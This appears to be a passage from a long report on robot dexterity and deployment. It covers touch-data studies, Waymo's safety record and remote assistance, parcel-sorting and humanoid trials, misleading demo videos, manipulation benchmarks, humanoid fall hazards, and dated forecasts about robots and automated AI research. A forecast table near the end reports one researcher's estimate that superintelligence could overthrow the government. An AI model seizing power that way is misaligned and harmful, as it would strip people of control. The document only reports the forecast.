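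More touch data seem to help, but few experiments isolate the effect. When Li and colleagues trained a robot policy further on their recordings, its success rate on four tasks rose from 22.5 to 57.5 percent. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the success rate on three tasks rose from 0 to 84 percent as the researchers added 1,000 human demonstrations. Both sets of new recordings contained video as well as touch, so the video may have caused some of the improvement.

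In a cleaner test, Chen and colleagues pretrained two models on the same images with the same computing power, but discarded the touch data for one of them. On the real robot, success was 52 percent with touch data and 44 percent without, a difference of four successes in 50 attempts that could easily be chance. On a benchmark with a different robot and no touch sensors, keeping the touch data in pretraining raised success from 52 to 72 percent over more than a thousand attempts. A third test showed almost no change. With only 100 hours of touch data, success on the real robot was 40 percent, lower than with none, so small collections may be of little use.

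A larger archive of touch data would not be very expensive. If 500 people each wore recording gloves for 2,000 hours, they would produce a million hours of data in a year. At $20 an hour, wages would be $20 million, plus the cost of the gloves. The main gap is therefore data that nobody has paid to collect, rather than sensors that nobody can make, although there is still no skin that survives years of work. Contact hidden from view can be a method barrier for a robot with only cameras. Once the robot has touch sensors, the remaining problem is mostly the cost of data and replacement parts.

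The archive could lose value as sensors improve. A photograph from 2005 is still useful for training a vision model, but readings from one glove don't match those from another. *OpenViTac* (2026) names these differences as one reason training on touch at scale is difficult. Yuan and colleagues' 3,000 hours came from 21 kinds of sensor. They adapted their pretrained policy to two kinds absent from its pretraining, using 50 to 100 new demonstrations per task. It succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same design without the touch pretraining. Old recordings can therefore keep some of their value when the hardware changes.

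## What robots do reliably outside the laboratory

Self-driving cars hardly need a sense of touch, because they are designed to avoid contact with the things around them. More time and money have also gone into developing them than into any other robot that works in places that haven't been prepared for it. They are therefore the longest test of how well machines can deal with the physical world without handling objects.

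### Twenty years of driverless cars

In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry got a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Company leaders predicted much faster progress than followed. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use a driverless car within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, Arizona. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

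Growth has been fast since then. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and was operating in 15 US cities by October 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

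Waymo also publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 3 crashes causing death or serious injury, while human drivers would be expected to have 58 over the same distance. That is a 95 percent reduction, but because the number of crashes is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

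Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end injury crashes fell only by about half, from an expected 169 to 88, which makes sense because the car in front can often do little to prevent them.

The comparison has limits. Waymo did the calculation itself, and the human figures leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars drive on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare precisely, since the US average is about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four over the distance Waymo had driven. But these limits are unlikely to account for a difference of almost 20 to 1 on city streets.

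### Lasers, maps and older engineering

Waymo's latest design has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars. The lidars measure distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has traveled 60 meters, to an object 30 meters away and back. Tesla relies on cameras. When it started a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, an employee rode in the passenger seat.

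Extra sensors help because engineers know how to combine measurements of different quality. If two sensors estimate the distance to a truck as d₁ and d₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best simple combination is

d = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a lidar measures a distance as 30 meters with an error of 0.1 meters, and a camera measures it as 32 meters with an error of 2 meters. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its squared error gives 30.005 meters, so the camera barely changes the estimate. In fog, the lidar's error might also rise to 2 meters, and the same formula would then give 31 meters. The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, repeats this kind of calculation many times a second as objects move.

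Goldberg calls such methods "good old-fashioned engineering" and has been told that Waymo's success comes from combining them with learned models. Engineers can test, repair or replace each part separately, which is difficult in a single network trained end to end.

### The people who answer the cars' questions

When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it requests advice from an employee in a remote office. The software can accept or reject the advice, and the employee doesn't steer the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these employees were on duty at any time in February, when the company had 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one employee for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of an employee's time per ride.

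*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes an inquiry in which seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Hubbard has since reported, from California's data, that Waymo's cars in the state stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles.

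Remote agents' advice can be wrong. In one case cited by the senator's office, federal investigators found that a car had illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues that the car and its remote helper should be judged on whether they are safe together. Koopman (2026) also points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the industry still needs helpers. Waymo's cars had help available for all the miles in its crash record, so the record measures the safety of the combination and can't show how well the cars would do alone.

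### Cones and school buses

In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the company's cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

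Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars over this problem, after some of them drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It had also kept its cars off California's freeways for more than two months, until late July. After the November ban, it stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

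Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. The company updated its software in late 2025 because the cars were passing stopped buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating 2,895 cars because most of the violations came after the update. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

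The long tail in driving consists of the many ways familiar things can be arranged, such as a school bus half hidden by a truck or traffic cones that close one lane but not the next. Waymo's cars have driven the equivalent of more than 300 human lifetimes, yet they still make mistakes that most new drivers avoid. Similarly, the Go program KataGo plays better than any professional but overlooks a ring of stones that an amateur would notice. Because every Waymo car runs much the same software, three of them can make the same mistake in the same place, but a fix that works also reaches all of them.

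On city streets, the remaining failures of self-driving cars now do less harm than the failures of human drivers. People who expect learning and scale to succeed can fairly say that the cars did not need to overcome every difficulty to reach this point. A skeptic in 2015 could have accurately listed many things that confused self-driving cars, but the list would have been a poor guide to how they perform in 2026.

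The doubters can fairly say that this took lasers, maps, hand-designed modules, people on call and well over a decade, as well as more data. It has also been expensive. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles that quarter without a rider.

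Self-driving cars are strong evidence that machines can learn to perceive and move through uncontrolled environments, but weak evidence about whether robots can learn to handle objects. A car has little to control beyond steering, acceleration and braking, and it never has to pick anything up.

### A hundred million parcels

Sorting parcels involves physical contact, but the task tolerates some error. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes machines that pick up and sort packages in postal facilities and warehouses. Goldberg reported in 2025 that the machines had sorted over 100 million packages in four years and, because many ran at once, had recorded 22 years of robot data. That is more than 20 times the largest teleoperated dataset he knew of.

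The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help out. If the 22 years count operating time, the robots handled about 520 packages an hour, or one every seven seconds. Three drops an hour would mean a failure rate of about 0.6 percent. That rate would be too high for handling wine glasses, but most parcels survive a fall, and someone can put them back. The job suited robots early in large part because their failures do little harm.

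A sorting robot can produce training data with almost no extra labor. Its cameras record the parcel, and its software stores where it chose to grip and how the motors moved. A loss of suction or a missing barcode scan can show whether the parcel fell, so no one has to label the example by hand. Engineers retrain the policy on these records and send the new version to every machine. If it works better, more customers buy machines, which record more data. Goldberg calls this cycle a "data flywheel".

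Working at this scale also produces many failures to learn from, even though each machine rarely fails. At a failure rate of 0.6 percent, handling 100 million packages would result in about 600,000 failures.

But the 22 years of data from handling parcels include no shirts or frying pans. Goldberg's plan is to move on to similar jobs, as Ambi has done by going from sorting packages to stacking them, and Waymo by going from city streets to merging onto highways. Waymo's trouble on freeways shows that a similar job can have its own rare cases.

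### Humanoids and arms at work

Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are arms that repeat programmed movements. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and many went to laboratories, schools and shows.

A few humanoids have done real jobs for long enough to produce figures:

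| Robot | Work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW plant in South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts for welding | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours |
| Agility's Digit, GXO warehouse in Georgia | Moving plastic totes | 100,000 totes in about 17 months |
| UBTech's Walker S2, factories in China | Stacking boxes and checking quality | 30 to 50 percent of a person's productivity |
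| 1X's NEO, a reporter's home-robot trial | Loading a dishwasher | Three items in five minutes, with a person steering |

The manufacturers published the first three results themselves between November 2025 and January 2026. Some are modest when calculated per hour or per day. Figure's robot averaged 72 parts an hour, although its target of three parts every 84 seconds would allow about 128. It may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line. Digit averaged fewer than 300 totes per working day, which a person moving one every 30 seconds could finish in under two and a half hours.

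Figure set a target of no human interventions per shift, but the target doesn't show how many occurred. In October 2025, 1X offered its home robot NEO for $20,000, with the option of having an employee steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO that month did not see it do anything without a person steering it.

Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that humanoids are the best solution for very few jobs today. A wheeled robot has a stable base, so for a simple job like moving a block it can plan in terms of positions. A humanoid also has to plan forces, velocities and accelerations, or it may fall over when it reaches out. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested that a group of specialized robots could match a person's range of abilities without any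 of them being humanoid.

Biswas sees rapid progress. At RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, humanoids used to need people following them to catch them if they fell. The 2026 event had 55 humanoid teams and a demonstration match with 11 robots on each side. Biswas credits better hardware and walking policies trained in simulation.

General-purpose arms mounted on a table or a wheeled base don't have to balance, and some already fold laundry or napkins for businesses. They usually do only one step of a job. To do the whole laundry job, a robot would also have to carry the basket, sort the clothes, load and empty the machine, and hang up and iron the clothes. No robot system could reliably do all of that in October 2026, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

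### What a video can hide

Company videos make robots look much more reliable than they are, and they can do so without any fakery. Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly in 20 percent of attempts. If the company films 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99 percent.

Cuts in a demonstration video can hide how often a robot fails. A robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 80 percent of the time completes all ten only about 11 percent of the time. But if the crew films each step separately and repeats it until it works, they need about 12 or 13 takes on average, and the finished video shows no failures. Newman mentions an impressive demonstration with "a suspiciously large number of camera cuts" and warns that editing can also make a robot look faster than it is. Viewers may also be unable to tell that someone off camera is controlling the robot.

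Public competitions give developers less room to select what viewers see. Newman found both impressive feats and spectacular failures in recordings of the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. One robot, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But a running track is flat and predictable. Writing in The Conversation, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University suggests asking instead whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar object, whether it can detect and correct its own mistakes, and how long it can work before someone has to step in.

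### Shared tests of manipulation

Several research groups have built tests that let outsiders compare policies under the same conditions. RoboChallenge runs other people's policies on its own robot arms. Its first set, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks with ten attempts at each, and entrants can train on recorded demonstrations of every task. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, organized by a Stanford team, uses 50 long household tasks in simulation and gives partial credit for unfinished ones.

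| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Table30, real robots | October 2025 | 43% of attempts |
| Table30, real robots | January 2026 | 50% of attempts |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulation | December 2025 | 26% of available credit |

The rise on Table30 is 23 more successes in 300 attempts, so luck could account for part of it. The scores are also about a year old, and companies have since announced much better models. They are still useful for judging the claims companies were making at the time. Generalist's 99 percent, for example, was an average over three tasks that the company had chosen.

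RoboArena, a project by researchers at seven universities, takes a different approach. Each laboratory has the same type of robot arm, and an evaluator there makes up a task, such as putting a marker in a mug. Two policies then try it in the same scene, and the evaluator says which did better without knowing which policy is which. The organizers turn over 600 such comparisons into a ranking, using a formula like the one behind chess ratings:

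P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the two policies' ratings. If A's rating is one point higher than B's, A should win about 73 percent of the time. Evaluators invent the tasks on the spot, so nobody can prepare for them, and this makes the comparison a better test of generality than a fixed list of tasks. However, the ranking shows only which policy is better, and even the best one may still perform poorly. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried one of Physical Intelligence's models without training it further, and it completed simple tasks between 20 and 50 percent of the time.

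### Holson's fifteen challenges

Benjie Holson's 2025 list was meant for humanoids and has five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Physical Intelligence showed robots doing the ten tasks in bold:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob | Push through a self-closing door with a lever handle | **Pull open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through** |
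| Laundry | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | **Turn a sock the right way out** | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | **Clean a window with spray and a paper towel** | **Make a peanut butter sandwich** | **Unlock a lock with a key** |
| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks | **Use a dog-waste bag** | **Peel an orange** |
| Wet work | **Wipe a counter** | **Clean peanut butter off its own hand** | **Wash a greasy pan** |

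The robots that did this had two arms with simple grippers and no legs, so they were not humanoids. Brooks, who works with Holson, cited the list in September 2025 as evidence of how far robots were from human dexterity, and singled out the shirt and the peanut butter. By late December, Physical Intelligence's robots could clean off the peanut butter but still couldn't hang up the shirt.

Physical Intelligence explained that its gripper was too wide to fit inside the shirt's sleeve. More demonstrations would not change that, so the shirt is an example of a method barrier for this robot, one that a narrower hand might remove. The robot also needed a small tool to peel the orange, which a person peels with fingernails. Four of the other missing tasks are probably within its robots' abilities, because the company had shown harder tasks in the same events.

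Holson's list is a test of whether a robot can do a task at all. These robots succeed about half the time, so they would need help far more often than Ambi's sorting machines. A failed attempt to wash a pan can also leave a bigger mess than a dropped parcel.

### Why a sprinting robot may be unsafe to stand beside

A robot running 100 meters in 8.64 seconds averages 11.6 meters per second, the speed at which an object dropped from almost seven meters hits the ground. Most working humanoids move far more slowly, but they can still hurt someone by falling over.

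Brooks explains that people walk with springy legs, storing energy in their tendons at each step and getting some of it back. Most humanoids are stiff and stay up by using strong motors to correct every wobble. Many use a version of a method that tracks the zero-moment point, the place under the foot where the ground's push is centered. In a simple model, its position is

p = x − (h/g)a

where x is the horizontal position of the robot's center of mass, h is its height, a is its horizontal acceleration, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The robot stays balanced only while p is under its foot. If h is 0.9 meters and the foot extends 10 centimeters in front of the center of mass, the robot can slow down by no more than about 1.1 meters per second squared before it has to take a step or start tipping forward. A correction puts extra energy into the robot, and the legs normally remove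 it by pushing against the ground over the next few tenths of a second. If the robot falls instead, the legs may swing freely and hit whatever is nearby.

Brooks warns that large humanoids are physically very different from small ones, although people who feel safe around the small ones often assume the large ones will be much the same. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight. Brooks estimates that its motors must then put in eight times as much energy to keep it upright, perhaps more. A leg's strength depends on its cross-sectional area, which grows only fourfold, so the larger robot needs proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

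Doubling a robot's size multiplies the energy released in a fall by 16. That energy is mgh, and doubling the size multiplies the mass, m, by eight and the height of the center of mass, h, by two. A robot 90 centimeters tall that weighs 8 kilograms, with its center of mass halfway up, releases about 35 joules when it falls flat. A copy twice as tall weighs 64 kilograms and releases about 565 joules. These figures exclude any energy the motors add.

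Brooks advises staying at least three meters from a full-size robot while it is walking, and was once much too close to Agility's Digit robot when it fell. Agility's robots did store energy in springs, as a reader pointed out, but another commenter, who appears to work for Agility, replied that motors that imitate springiness had replaced the fiberglass springs. The commenter also argued that keeping humanoids in a separate work area follows normal industrial practice, and called the company's two-year plan for a robot that could safely leave that area "conservative", but Brooks wasn't persuaded.

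Existing safety rules fit walking robots badly. An emergency stop usually cuts the power, which halts a wheeled robot but can make a two-legged one collapse. International guidance for robot arms that work beside people also limits how hard they may press, for example to about 140 newtons on the chest. The 64-kilogram robot would press with about 630 newtons just by lying on someone. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, reports that researchers have also been slow to adopt existing standards. Most of those studies concern physical safety, including ways to avoid collisions and cope with falls. To help someone out of bed, a walking robot will need both better hands and the ability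 to fall without endangering the person next to it.

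## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Since the 1970s, researchers have been predicting when capable robots will arrive. Moravec based his predictions on computing power. He expected robots to match the skills of an animal, and eventually a person, once their computers were about as powerful as that animal's or person's brain.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec's 1998 estimate begins with the retina, because researchers understood what it does and had written programs that do similar work. It detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

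1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. He compared this estimate with the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, which worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth as much. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that share of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured the share, so the comparison does little to confirm the estimate.

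AI programs in 1998 had about 500 MIPS of computing power. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 doublings. If computing power doubled every year, as it seemed to be doing in the late 1990s, it would reach that level around 2016. If it doubled every two years, as it did before the 1980s, it would take until 2033. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

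His first dates were much earlier. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that an effort like the Apollo program could build such a computer in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the requirement to 10 trillion, which he expected in a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he raised it to 100 trillion, but the date hardly moved because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, did not think scale was the obstacle. He thought that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed new ideas, and joked that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

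### The computers came before the robots

Moravec's hardware forecast has nearly come true, with three years left. In January 2025 NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card that does about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. It reaches that speed only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once, as in edge detection. Memory is much further behind. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, a total of about 3,000 times the card's 32 gigabytes.

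Robots have also benefited from more computing power. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) lists "amazing amounts of compute" on board among the reasons this is a golden age for deploying robots.

Moravec also set dates for his four generations of robots:

| Generation | Due | MIPS | What it would do | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
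| Lizard | 2010 | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, once programmed | Failed |
| Mouse | About 2020 | 100,000 | Adapt and learn on the job | Late; some robots improve with practice, usually at one task |
| Monkey | About 2030 | 5 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing in simulation | Open; works well for walking |
| Human | 2040 | 100 million | Reason and generalize | Open for robots |

He forecast a more modest product more accurately. In 1999 he described small robot vacuum cleaners that would learn their way around a home and return to a dock to recharge, and these are now common. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

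The timetable also put reasoning last, as an addition to robots that could already see and handle things. But AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics before any robot could do most simple chores, which is the order Moravec predicted with his image of the rising flood.

Moravec said it would count against his view that computing power was the main obstacle if robots still lacked some skills even with enough power to match a whole brain. The clearest evidence comes from the first generation of robots he forecast, which did not appear even though ordinary computers passed 5,000 MIPS years before 2010.

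One explanation is that Moravec was right that robots lacked computing power but underestimated how much they needed. A policy with three billion parameters might take in 800 image patches and words before each decision. Processing each patch or word takes about two operations per parameter, so a decision takes roughly 5 trillion operations. Two decisions a second would take 10 million MIPS, or 2,000 times his figure for a lizard.

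But Moravec's estimate also left out things that a faster chip doesn't supply. Although he correctly expected companies to train robot software on large computers and copy it into many machines, he didn't account for the recordings needed to train it. And because he based the estimate on brain tissue, it didn't cover hands or skin. The failure of the 2010 forecast therefore rules out only the narrow claim that robots needed little beyond the computing power he estimated. The remaining problem could still be mostly data, cost or method.

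### Brooks keeps score

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are the main ones about robots and driverless cars, from Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
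| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of one major US city | 2032 | Failed, though Brooks disputes it |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certain to hold |
| Robots that carry parcels from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in a lab, 2028 in use | First date held; second almost certain to hold |
| Robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing | 2028 | Almost certain to hold |
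| Robots that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a lab, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | First date held; others open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030, and by 2040 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | 2048 | Open |

The first row is the most important miss. Brooks acknowledged at the start of 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He won't count it as driverless because people help the cars remotely. He has a point about the cars' dependence on that help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that some cars waited and blocked intersections. Still, a passenger who heard "not before 2032" in 2018 would not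 have expected to ride alone in the back seat by 2024.

In July 2026 Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten major cities by the end of the year. It was in 15 US cities by October, although 50 by the end of 2027 still looks unachievable.

Predictions of this kind are also easy to get right, because someone who thought that nothing would ever happen could write "no earlier than 2028" beside every item and score perfectly. The forecast for robot hands is riskier, since it also fails if they have not arrived by 2040. Brooks marks himself generously in places. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction, although they are deep learning networks.

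His caution looks better next to what others were saying. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

Brooks thinks people make such errors because they confuse processes that run at different speeds, namely a research idea, the excitement about it, its large-scale deployment and its effect on the economy. In the August 2026 essay on time scales, he writes that people often jump between them and so make "outrageously wrong" predictions. By that reasoning, a video of a robot washing a pan shows that a research idea is working, but is little help in predicting when people will own such a robot.

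Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This will be hard to score because he has set no test and allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

### What companies and roboticists have promised

Tesla missed its recent short-term robotaxi targets. Brooks reports that in October 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, then in November spoke of doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60. Musk also wanted to expand to six more places, including Phoenix and Miami, by the end of 2025, but Tesla reached none of them by then.

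The boldest forecasts about humanoid robots have not yet reached their deadlines. Brooks cites the head of one company who expects humanoids in 10 percent of US households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Manufacturers shipped around 13,000 worldwide in 2025. To meet the forecast, shipments would have to nearly quadruple every year through 2030, and every robot would have to go to a different American home. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38 percent a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, manufacturers would ship about 190,000 humanoids from 2026 through 2030.

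In Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, the chief executive of Neura Robotics predicts that this will happen within two to five years, which means by the end of 2031 even if counted from December 2026. Others in the industry are more cautious. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that humanoids were the right idea but the technology wasn't ready, and compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

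Three researchers have made forecasts that have not yet come due. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that robots would probably be able to run a household on their own by about 2030. Holson estimated that home robots were at least six years away, which means 2032 or later. Goldberg predicted that humanoid butlers won't arrive within ten years, a period that ends in 2035.

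Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) gives a much slower forecast. The study found that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. This forecast describes a cost barrier and depends on the price trend, which could change if companies started making household robots by the million.

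Anthropic also estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that pace, they still couldn't do half of the tasks now beyond them in 34 years. But most of the record behind this estimate comes from before robots learned from large amounts of data.

### Whether automated research would shorten the wait

The newest argument for a short wait is that AI will soon do AI research, and that the resulting systems will work out how to control robots so people won't have to.

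In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research suits machines because it has clear measures of success. A lab can try an idea, see whether the model's error falls, and keep the idea without understanding why it worked. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was already making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

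In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he thinks that once AI research is automated, present weaknesses such as the need for so much data will "melt away relatively quickly". Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can keep producing large gains from a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil puts the chance of such gains in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

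Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, is also worried about the next year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. These forecasts are all still open:

| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence could overthrow the government, if nobody slows AI down | One chance in three by November 2027 |
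| Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | AI controls robots doing simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed | 2027 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil now forecasts earlier dates than before. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil expected AI to do everything people can do remotely by around 2045, a forecast that excluded physical work. Erdil has also told Epoch AI that some predictions from 2023 were too conservative, particularly those about mathematics.

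The laundry forecast is the easiest to check, and robots are getting close. The French company Gobano Robotics says its robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help and succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, as Nikitas (2026) reports in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*. At one towel every 30 seconds, that would be about 11 failures in 2,160 towels. But Erdil's forecast is about speed, which a success rate doesn't measure, and towels are among the simplest things in a laundry basket. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still ranks towel folding among the trickiest tasks robots have taken on.

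### What would speed up, and what would still take time

Automated researchers could speed up any step that happens inside a computer. They could invent algorithms that learn more from each recording, write better simulations of friction and cloth, and test thousands of hand designs before anyone builds one. If robots are held back by a missing algorithm, automated research could remove that barrier sooner than other kinds.

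Data is a harder case. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study which found that better data explained more of the recent progress in pretraining language models than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering existing text and generating more. AI could filter a million hours of video in the same way, but filtering can't recover forces that nobody recorded.

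Robot research also lacks such a convenient measure of success. Prediction error isn't always a reliable guide to whether a robot will succeed, so researchers have to run physical tests. They need about 3,200 attempts with each policy to distinguish a 90 percent success rate from a 92 percent one. At a minute per attempt, 100 robots could finish in just over an hour if they could reset the scene themselves. Physical tests are therefore slow mainly for laboratories with few robots.

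The same goes for collecting experience. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI have discussed what 100,000 self-improving robots might do. Working around the clock, they would record 100,000 years of experience in one year, as much as Goldberg's entire data gap. Factories install more than 500,000 industrial robots a year, so building 100,000 is possible, but somebody has to pay for them and find them varied work.

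Other steps are harder to run in parallel. If P is the time a project spends on physical work, S the time it spends on thinking and programming, and k how much faster AI does the second part, the total is

T = P + S/k

Suppose a new robot hand takes ten years to develop, four of them for building and testing. Doing the other six years of work ten times as fast would cut the total to 4.6 years, and even infinitely fast research would still leave four. AI could also shorten the building and testing by getting the design right with fewer prototypes, but some of that time would remain.

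Faster testing can reproduce only some of the wear on a robot hand. A warehouse gripper closes about four million times a year, and a test rig that closes it once a second could reach that number in seven weeks. But rubber also hardens and grease dries out with age. Testing a thousand hands side by side would reveal rare faults sooner, though not necessarily those that appear only in the fifth year.

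Certification takes time for a similar reason. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a household robot seriously injures someone less than once in ten million hours requires about 30 million hours of operation without such an injury. Ten thousand robots running continuously would take about four months, but they would already have to be in homes. Regulators might accept simulations as part of the evidence once they had reason to trust them.

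A very capable AI might avoid much of this delay by making better use of existing robots. Remote control gives a rough idea of how much that would help, because a human mind controls the robot's body. 1X's NEO took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher under remote control, which suggests that better intelligence alone would not make it quick at housework. But remote control is clumsy, and GEN-1 already works faster than the people who taught it, so software can do better than a human operator.
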